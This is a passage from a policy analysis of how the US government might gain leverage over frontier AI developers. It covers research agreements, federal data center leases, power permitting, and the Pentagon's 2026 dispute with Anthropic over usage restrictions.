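Federal scientific data may be less useful to AI developers than the size of the collection suggests. The executive order calls it the largest in the world, but much of it consists of measurements and simulations that would do little for a chatbot. The contracts also limit what companies can do with the data. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which contains the standard terms for Genesis projects, allows laboratories and their partners to use only cloud services that prevent the provider from keeping their data or training on it. Protected data can go into a generative AI service only if the data's owner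 approves and the service is set not to learn from it.

A company can still profit from a project's results. Under one option in the sample terms, it receives a permanent right to deploy the project's models in the United States, while the government keeps the right to use them. For two years after the award ends, the company needs the department's permission to give foreign-controlled organisations any non-public data or rights from the project. Releasing a model free to everyone is exempt, so a company could publish it worldwide but might not be allowed to license it privately to a Canadian firm.

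### Is there a safety condition?

Under the sample agreements, the laboratory and its partner must carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing before releasing any model or dataset that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In red-team testing, testers try to get harmful results from the model or dataset. The laboratory and its partner must also write a risk plan based on the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and keep records detailed enough for a safety audit. They may restrict access to a high-risk model or decide not to release it.

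These safety terms are stronger than those South Korea or India has set for its developers, but they are part of agreements for individual research projects. For example, if Anthropic and a laboratory retrained a version of Claude to design enzymes, the terms would cover that version if it met the description of a dangerous model. They would not normally cover the next general version of Claude, which Anthropic trains on its own chips for its own customers.

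The agreement distinguishes between what a company brings to a project, called "background" artifacts, and what the project creates. A frontier developer's existing model is a background artifact. The other participants may use it for the project, and the developer keeps all other rights to it.

Frontier developers would also find the safety terms easy to meet, because they already test whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons. University teams and small companies might not, so the terms would probably require more of them. The department published these documents as samples, and negotiators can alter them for a particular award.

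Neither the department nor the companies have announced any safety condition on a developer's main models as part of the memorandums or the shared machines. The executive order requires strict vetting of users, cybersecurity and compliance with export controls, but those rules protect the government's data and equipment, so a developer could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model to the public.

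### Expertise that companies can't buy

The government has a much stronger position in testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge. Under US law, nuclear weapons design information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and only people with the right clearance may see it. A developer therefore cannot lawfully check for itself whether its model gives useful advice on building a nuclear bomb. It needs people who know the correct answers, and nearly all of them work for the government or its contractors.

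NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in a classified setting in 2024. It then worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that sorts users' conversations into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's uncleared staff were allowed to read, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on several hundred artificial questions, the classifier caught about 95% of those about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, on subjects such as nuclear medicine. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations, many of them about nuclear weapons in the news.

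This case meets the tests of leverage better than any grant of computing time to a frontier developer. Anthropic wanted the help, had no comparable supplier and got a better safeguard than it could have built alone. The work took very little computing. NNSA needed only its experts' time and a way to share part of what they knew.

However, Anthropic was a willing partner. The case shows that government expertise can improve a developer's safeguards, but it is only weak evidence that this expertise can force a developer to accept unwelcome terms. Suppose NNSA said it would test a model only if the developer promised to delay the release until any problems were fixed. A developer that refused would lose the test, which a careless developer might even welcome, and the government would then face a public model whose dangers it hadn't measured. Withholding the test would hurt the government at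 least as much as the company, and the company would know that.

The laboratories' expertise would give the government more leverage if a law required developers to pass an evaluation before releasing a model. Developers would then have to satisfy evaluators who knew what to look for. Without that expertise, such a law would be hard to apply to nuclear risks.

The same argument is weaker in biology. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos to evaluate how well models that handle images and speech can help scientists in a laboratory. Los Alamos has good facilities and relevant experience, but universities and private companies also employ many biologists, and most of what they know is not secret. If the government's terms became too strict, OpenAI could hire other experts for much of the work.

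NNSA also has a limited number of cleared specialists, and they have other duties. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. If every developer wanted a full nuclear evaluation of every model, the government would run out of specialists' time long before it ran out of chips.

### Are the laboratories becoming dependent?

A sceptic could see the same agreements as a sign that the laboratories are becoming dependent on the companies' products. Large teams applying for $293 million of Genesis funding had to include a private partner, according to Wilkinson, and companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities or laboratories did. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch, especially if the company provided it free and later starts charging.

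The department has taken some precautions. It wants products made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should work with different suppliers' technology. It has agreements with four competing frontier developers and chips from AMD and Nvidia. If OpenAI left, a laboratory could move much of its work to Claude or Gemini, or to a model with freely downloadable weights, though adapting its software would take time.

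Under the sample agreements, either side can leave a project on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The laboratory keeps the government's rights to whatever the project has produced. But it can't keep using the company's background models without a separate licence, so it might own a retrained model that it no longer has permission to run. Equipment belongs to whoever paid for it, so a company could take back chips it had lent to the project.

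Venado is safer in that OpenAI can't simply switch the model off, because Los Alamos has it on its own machine, on a network the company can't reach from outside. Whether the laboratory could lawfully keep using it would depend on the contract. A laboratory that lost its supplier would also soon be working with an outdated model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by late 2026 it was far behind GPT-6.2.

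A laboratory that uses models through the cloud has less protection against losing access. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order about foreign users, a scientist relying on either one would presumably have lost access too. That interruption came from another part of the government, not from a company trying to pressure a laboratory.

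The shared machines would be hardest to replace. If AMD or Oracle withdrew hardware that it owned, the laboratory might lose its share of the capacity and have to wait years for Congress to fund another machine. The company would lose a site with power and have to move thousands of chips. Which side would lose more depends on the contract, which neither has made public.

The laboratories have long depended on chip suppliers, but their dependence on AI models is newer and still fairly limited. They did science without the models until recently. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's director, Darío Gil, denies taking money from other research to pay for the mission. If laboratories gave up staff or experiments because a model could do the work, it would become much harder to stop using the models.

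For now, the Department of Energy has firmer control over the laboratories than over the AI developers. Contractors run most of the laboratories, and the department can rewrite the contractors' duties. In July 2026 it prepared a new clause for the company that runs Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, setting out the company's obligations under the Genesis funding call. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted no comparable clause about their main business. If they left the Genesis Mission, they would lose some prestige and some valuable testers but keep their customers and nearly all their chips.

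## Do federal land, permits and power give more leverage than chips?

Opening a US data center a year late costs its owner about 5.5% of the data center's value, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. For the modelled 100-megawatt data center, worth about $10 billion over its life, a year's delay would cost $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the state withdrew its usual tax incentives. A government that can get a data center running sooner therefore has something valuable to offer without buying any chips.

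### What a year is worth

The model covers twelve years of a data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip earns $10 an hour at first and less as it ages, customers use 70% of the capacity, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. After the twelfth year, the model adds a resale value of eight times average annual operating earnings. It discounts future money to today's value at about 6% a year, after inflation.

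In the model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, even though the data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. The cost is this low because the owner gets most of that money later instead of losing it, and also pays for the chips later. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6% discount rate reduces its present value to about $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million, which is close to the model's result.

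This calculation leaves out what a developer might lose to competitors. A company that gets its computing a year late may release a weaker model and lose customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss this effect but don't estimate its cost. The starting price of $10 an hour may also be too high, because it is close to the price for renting a GB200 without a contract, and frontier developers usually sign long contracts at lower rates. In the model, 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to the data center's value. If the same ratio holds for decreases, a starting price of $8 would cut both the value and the cost of delay by about a third.

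The researchers say their analysis is similar for a one-gigawatt data center, because most costs grow in proportion to size. The table shows their results multiplied by ten.

| Change | Loss at 100 megawatts | Loss at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | $8.8 billion |
| One-year delay | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million | $4.4 billion |
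| Six-month delay | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | $3.4 billion |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | $1.8 billion |

Under the acceptance rule for free chips, a builder that would otherwise wait a year for its gigawatt of power should accept any condition costing less than $5.4 billion in total. That equals about $650 million a year over twelve years at the same discount rate, more than three times what Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation. To offer $5.4 billion in free computing at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a government would have to lend almost 250,000 chips for a year, about 50 times the size of the NAIRR pilot.

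This limit is lower if the builder has alternatives. If another site would open only three months later, the government's offer is worth $1.8 billion, or about $210 million a year, which would be just enough to cover a programme like Anthropic's.

The data center's builder may also be a different company from the AI developer. Opening a year early would let the builder collect rent sooner, but a condition on AI models would fall on the developer, its tenant. The builder could offer lower rent in return, but the two would have to agree on that before either could accept the government's terms.

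### Leases that would have covered the models

In January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden tried to use leases of federal land to impose conditions on frontier models. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for frontier data centers. Companies would lease the land, pay for everything and own what they built. The target was to have the data centers fully operating by the end of 2027.

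Section 4 instructed the departments to write ten requirements into their leases or contracts, as far as the law allowed. One required companies to follow government security standards for everything at the site, "including AI model weights", the data a thief would need to copy a model. Another required them to sign a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models". The memorandum had to cover any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site".

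The word "run" made the term unusually broad. If a developer had trained a model on its own chips in Texas and then served it to customers from a federal site, the memorandum would have covered that model. The sample agreements for research at the national laboratories don't cover a developer's main models in this way.

Other terms required government access to the models at or below market prices, and regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the assessments would cover useful military and intelligence applications as well as dangers.

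The evaluation term had a serious gap because it didn't specify what would happen if an evaluation found something dangerous. The order set no standard for a model to pass and gave the institute no power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, so the main change for them would have been that ending the tests would breach a lease.

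The order also made the land less attractive by requiring enough new clean power to match each data center's electricity use hour by hour. Arranging that power could have taken more time than using a federal site saved. If a developer had refused a lease, nobody could have been sure whether it objected to the evaluations or to the power rules.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before any company had leased a site under it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements", meaning diversity and clean-energy rules. The revocation also ended the order's terms on security and evaluation.

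The Trump administration's replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers developers more support with fewer requirements. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Qualifying projects can get loans, grants, tax incentives, quicker environmental reviews and federal sites. Leases on military land are supposed to support the Defense Department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". The order sets no conditions on the models that companies train or run.

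### How much of OpenAI's Ohio campus is federal?

Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio, was one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department listed in 2025 as possible locations for data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the department announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SB Energy planned ten gigawatts of data centers and ten gigawatts of new power generation.

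In August, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about eight gigawatts of the campus, according to its announcement (OpenAI 2026). That much power could run four to six million chips, several times as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, calls the campus a "frontier training AI data center". It is therefore the kind of project Biden's order was meant to cover.

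Most of SB Energy's data center complex in Pike County will probably stand on private land. The company's stock market filing describes 17 buildings with 8,024 megawatts of computing equipment. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that a substantial majority of the complex will be outside the Department of Energy's property. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that in June the company told a local broadcaster it had not decided how to divide the complex between federal and private land.

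The acreage figures don't settle it either. The whole federal site covers 3,700 acres, according to ENR, a construction magazine, but the cleanup of radioactive and other contamination will continue into the next decade. SB Energy's request for help from the Permitting Council, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a ten-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next door. The Federal Permitting Dashboard lists 1,300 acres, and the company's application to the state initially covered just over 1,000.

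By November, SB Energy had cut the area in its state application to less than 500 acres, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). The company still plans ten gigawatts and says some of its projects are not in that application. The cut could push more buildings onto federal land or other private land.

An evaluation clause in the federal lease would therefore have applied to only some of the buildings. Covering even one building could matter, because the average building will have 472 megawatts, enough for more than 250,000 chips. A clause worded like Biden's would cover any model running there. But OpenAI could avoid the clause by running its best models in the other buildings, or SB Energy could leave the federal land empty.

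The federal site doesn't seem to have saved much time so far. SB Energy broke ground in March 2026 and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, at least 21 months later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical US project takes about 24 months. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which is on private land, took 13 to 16 months to start running, depending on which start date is used.

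Portsmouth has high-voltage power lines that once served the enrichment plant, and OpenAI says the first phase will rely largely on existing equipment owned by AEP, the local utility. But a builder on neighbouring farmland can connect to the same grid, so the department can't reserve that advantage for companies that accept its lease.

### The terms at other federal sites

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for its first data centers: Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and its Idaho laboratory. Oak Ridge is no longer one of them. In July 2026 the department selected the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion complex at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The Army has put forward nine bases.

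The table compares the main terms of these offers, along with two agreements that don't depend on federal land.

| Offer | Main terms | Terms about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | New clean power, all costs, some US-made chips | Security of model weights, evaluations, government access |
| Portsmouth lease | New power plants, $4.2 billion of transmission, faster cleanup, emergency backup for the grid | None announced |
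| Paducah | Its own gas and battery plant | None announced |
| Army bases | Its own power, and backup for the base | None known |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | New power, grid upgrades, local hiring | None |
| Pike County's draft terms | At least $1.8 billion for schools and local governments if all 17 buildings go up | None among the payment terms |

The Portsmouth terms come from a fact sheet by the Department of Energy (2026). They are expensive, but SB Energy would have had to do much of what they require anyway. The local grid can't supply ten gigawatts, so a campus of that size needs new power plants and transmission lines whoever owns the land. Japan is also providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement. Paying for faster cleanup is a clearer effect of the lease, because the company would otherwise have no commercial reason to clean up a neighbour's uranium plant.

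The department had a prospective tenant that needed enormous amounts of power, and it could have asked for model evaluations in the same lease. It asked for electricity, construction and cleanup instead, so the Portsmouth case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have refused evaluations.

### The pledge that big developers signed

The federal government did get the largest developers to accept a condition on their whole data center business. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies promise to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and pay for the grid upgrades those centers need. They also promise to pay for power and equipment reserved for them, even if they don't use them. The other two commitments are to invest in local jobs and training and, where possible, to share backup generators when the grid is short of power.

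Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's ratepayer pledge in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presented the pledge as a way to let AI grow without raising household bills. In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors joined, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*.

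The companies had good reasons to sign besides pleasing the president. Rising electricity bills had made data centers unpopular, which slows approval. Electricity also costs less than 5% of revenue in the Carnegie model's standard case. By that model's figures, a company could pay double for power and still come out ahead if that let it open a data center a year sooner. Many developers were already building their own power plants because they couldn't wait for the grid.

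The pledge also has no penalties. According to the National Law Review, it isn't legally binding and nobody can sue a company for breaking it, although state regulators may cite it when they set electricity rates. The campaign group Public Citizen argues in *FERC Undermines Trump's Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, has already approved agreements with five Illinois data centers that leave households exposed to higher rates.

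Binding rules may follow. The Missoula Current reported that a House committee had unanimously passed a similar bill. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), FERC issued orders in June on how grid operators should connect large users, and its chair said the orders would help allocate costs fairly.

PJM, which runs the largest US grid, has proposed a tougher incentive. Each year it holds an auction to secure enough power plants for future demand. Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, it would leave new large users that don't bring their own supply out of that demand, according to the American Public Power Association. Such a data center could not count on the region having enough electricity for it. If FERC approves the plan, it will apply even to companies that never signed the pledge.

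The pledge is therefore better evidence of what developers will agree to than of what a government can make them do. They accepted a condition that was a small burden compared with a delay, fitted their existing plans and had no enforcement. A promise not to release a model until outside evaluators had finished testing it would take up time, which, judging by the Carnegie model, is probably what developers least want to give up.

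### Ways around a federal offer

A federal site has to compete with private land in states that welcome data centers. In Abilene, OpenAI's project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. In Indiana, construction and air-quality permitting went ahead in parallel, and Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running for Anthropic within 18 months. If the Energy Department offered a site that would take two years and came with an evaluation clause, either developer could reasonably choose private land in Texas instead.

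Developers can also save a year by generating their own electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues looked at 20 large US projects and found that those relying mainly on on-site power took an average of 13 months to start, compared with 25 for those relying on the grid. Their model uses more cautious estimates of 18 and 30 months, which are also a year apart. A company that can save this time by buying turbines doesn't need to make commitments about its models to a government in exchange for the same speedup.

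But turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028, and large turbines can take three years or more to arrive. On-site power usually costs more than grid power and becomes harder to manage at the scale of several gigawatts. Most operators treat it as a stopgap until they are connected to the grid. Power should therefore give governments more leverage as data centers grow, provided the government asking for the condition controls the grid connection.

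In the United States, the federal government mostly doesn't decide which projects get power first. Utilities and regional operators connect customers under rules that FERC and the states approve, and federal law forbids undue preference between customers. The Energy Department can't simply move a company up the queue because it has agreed to safety tests. The United Arab Emirates can tell its state-owned utilities which project to serve first, which is one reason it is the fastest of the ten countries in the Carnegie study, at about 22 months.

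The main American exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that supplies the Memphis area, where xAI built Colossus. But xAI had another way to get started. It installed about 460 megawatts of gas turbines there and ran some of them before it had formal air permits.

### What a permit can demand

Projects on private land can also need federal permits. SB Energy needs one from the Army Corps of Engineers because its Ohio project would disturb streams and wetlands, and the permit process has already changed the company's plans. A federal notice in September said that SB Energy had altered the project area "to avoid a cultural site", which delayed the decision. The company told Forster that it had several reasons for removing the land. The official estimate for completing the federal review is now January 29, 2027.

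A wetlands permit is poorly suited to conditions about AI, though. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), which involved a wetlands permit, the US Supreme Court held that when an agency demands property or money for a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the effects of the development and roughly proportionate to them. A developer would probably argue that testing a language model has nothing to do with the project's effects on wetlands. A lease gives the government more freedom to set conditions because it is acting as landowner, but leases cover only federal land.

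States and localities hold many of the other approvals. Even with federal support, SB Energy needs a water-quality certification from Ohio's environmental agency for its Portsmouth project. The agency found the application incomplete over the summer and asked for more information. The Ohio Power Siting Board must also approve the first gas plant and about 50 miles of new high-voltage line, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026).

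Pike County, which has far less money and expertise than the Energy Department, has bargained hard over taxes. Buildings on federal land would be exempt from property tax, but most of the campus will not be on federal land. Under draft terms published by Pike County (2026), SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion for a 15-year tax exemption on each of the 17 buildings. It would pay another $300 million upfront if a new port authority exempted its construction materials from sales tax.

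*Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the county commissioners approved the document on November 18, hours after officials had finalised it. The document isn't binding, but if it becomes a contract, payments in the rural county will average at least $100 million a year over 15 years. The county has real influence over a frontier developer's landlord, but it is using that influence to fund schools and townships.

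### When voters refuse

Many communities would rather have no data center at all. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents there and elsewhere worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution rather than the safety of AI models.

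These votes could make federal land more valuable, because local zoning rules usually have less force there and every town that bans data centers removes an alternative. But the votes covered a small part of the country, and a developer can still look for a county or state more open to data centers. The federal government would also lose political support if it put a data center beside a town that had just voted against one.

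A federal moratorium on building AI data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would remove the American alternatives all at once. If Congress passed one and exempted only developers that accepted outside evaluation, a developer that refused would have to build abroad or make do with the computing it already had. The government's leverage would then come from a law rather than an offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the moratorium is unlikely to take effect, and they oppose it because they fear it would give up the benefits of AI and help authoritarian competitors.

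They prefer that governments offer faster reviews to projects that meet set criteria, as Britain does in its AI Growth Zones. Their suggested criteria include clean power, paying for grid upgrades and using less electricity when the grid is under strain. A government could add model evaluation to the list. This would work best where ordinary approvals are slow. But it also gives governments a reason to keep them slow, since speeding up permits for everyone would leave less to offer in return for conditions.

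### After the money is in the ground

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargains between governments and foreign mining and oil companies changed. Before a company built a mine, it could ask for low taxes and threaten to go elsewhere. Once the company had spent the money, it couldn't move the mine, so the government could demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the company's original terms became obsolete as soon as its position weakened.

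A data center ties its owner to a site less than a mine does. Bank of America estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's cost, and the owner can move the chips if another building has power for them. Only the remaining 20% or so, for the building, electrical systems and cooling, has to stay. The owner must also buy new chips every few years and can install them somewhere else. But a threat to move is credible only if the owner has somewhere to go, and powered buildings are scarce.

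Most of the money invested at Portsmouth will belong to someone other than OpenAI. SB Energy will build and own the data centers, and OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it is ready. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion to protect the owners if OpenAI fails to pay, though OpenAI would have to reimburse it. If the government demanded more once construction was under way, SB Energy and its lenders would feel the pressure first. OpenAI would risk losing capacity that it needs for future models and could not quickly replace.

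The government should have the most leverage while the campus is partly built. The first 800 megawatts are a tenth of what OpenAI has leased. The rest depends on new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing, and construction runs until 2032. By 2029, SB Energy may have invested billions of dollars in Ohio and still need public approval for most of the project.

Companies know about this risk and use contracts to limit it. Pike County would promise its tax exemption for 15 years, and in return it would receive $120 million in early payments whether or not any building was operating. A signed federal lease also binds the government, so the Energy Department would normally need the tenant's consent to add evaluations to an existing lease. Congress could impose evaluations by law, but it could do that on private land too, without a lease.

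A government that reopens its agreements also deters future builders. The department wants companies to build at several other sites, and those companies will notice how it treats SB Energy. Adding terms when a tenant asks for something new, such as more land, would do less damage. SB Energy has not yet announced how many of its 17 buildings will be on federal land, so it may still have to ask for more.

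## Is a government stronger as a buyer of AI than as a supplier of compute?

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy up to $200 million of AI work from Anthropic over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Lending Anthropic a machine the size of the NAIRR pilot would have been worth slightly more in cash terms. But some customers are harder to replace than others, and in February 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the contract.

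### What a buyer can offer

Google, OpenAI and xAI signed Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling in mid-2025. These sums are tiny compared with the developers' sales. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Even if both had received their full $200 million in a single year, the Pentagon would have provided only 0.4% of that revenue.

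Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The Pentagon contract's share of it therefore fell from about 1% to 0.2% in five months. (Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some competitors, but not by enough to matter here.)

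A government could become a much bigger customer. It would have to spend about $2.4 billion a year to provide 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate. The US government could afford this, since it spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. It would also get useful software for its money, whereas lending chips to a developer takes them from researchers.

The government also controls access to classified work, which no other customer can offer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 it received the highest levels of approval for handling unclassified government data in the cloud. These approvals can help a company sell to banks and hospitals that worry about security. Defense contractors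 had also built Claude into their own products. Losing the Pentagon's approval could therefore cost a developer much more than the Pentagon itself pays.

### What the Pentagon demanded

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the public version. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

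These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

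Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a private company a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officers could call the company for permission when they needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would hardly have time to wait for permission. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the disputed limits.

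Anthropic's earlier concessions are the best evidence that governments have leverage as buyers. At the Pentagon's request, the company gave up most of the restrictions it had written. No grant of public compute has been shown to achieve as much. However, the concessions changed the terms for only one customer and made them less restrictive.

### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

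The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The Biden administration used another part of the act in 2023 to require developers to report on their largest training runs. It is less clear whether the act could force a company to sell a product on terms it has never offered, and Anthropic would probably have challenged such an order in court. If the government had won, Anthropic would have had no right to refuse, so the size of the contract would no longer have mattered.

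The district court later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile. Invoking the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon never did, would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security, whereas the supply-chain label treated it as a danger.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

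Taken literally, that last sentence threatened Anthropic's supply of chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military and also provide most of Anthropic's computing under contracts worth at least $276 billion. If the ban had been lawful and they had obeyed it, Anthropic could not have kept running its models for long. The government was trying to influence who could sell computing to a frontier developer, although it owned only a few thousand chips itself.

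The administration's lawyers later described a much narrower ban. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. Contractors could even use it as a general tool for writing software for the Pentagon, unless the department separately told them not to.

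### The contract and the designation

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the measures would have cost it at least 20 times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to overestimate the loss, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

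Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The table separates the measures, because the government had very different legal powers to take them.

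| Measure | What Anthropic stood to lose | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own contracts | Up to $100 million a year under the 2025 agreement | The Pentagon is free to choose another supplier |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law | Sales to the Pentagon, and use of Claude in contractors' work on its systems | Upheld on appeal; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
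| Designation under an older law on military systems | Work on national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Ban across all federal agencies | All other federal sales | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Ban on business with military contractors | Potentially most of its cloud computing and many large customers | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Defense Production Act | The right to refuse | Never used |

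Only the first measure uses ordinary purchasing power. An ordinary customer can stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but can't tell the company's other customers and suppliers to stop doing business with it. The district court made the same distinction, holding that the wider measures were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power".

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the threats. It may have thought that giving in would do it more harm than the threatened measures, since it held that dropping the two limits would undermine its founding purpose. It may also have expected the courts to help, and a judge blocked the measures within a month. The case shows that a severe threat can fail, but not what Anthropic would have done if faced with a ban it could not challenge.

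Anthropic's sales still grew quickly, rising to $47 billion by late May. This growth proves little about the effect of the wider bans, because the court had suspended them in March. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, so Anthropic could evidently grow without the Pentagon. The company is more cautious in its prospectus. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it warns investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

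### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeals court brief that it filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The other case, which also covered the president's order and Hegseth's announcement, began before Judge Rita Lin in California.

Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government's lawyers had stopped relying on that claim, because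 Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered.

Lin also thought the government's own behaviour was hard to reconcile with a genuine belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

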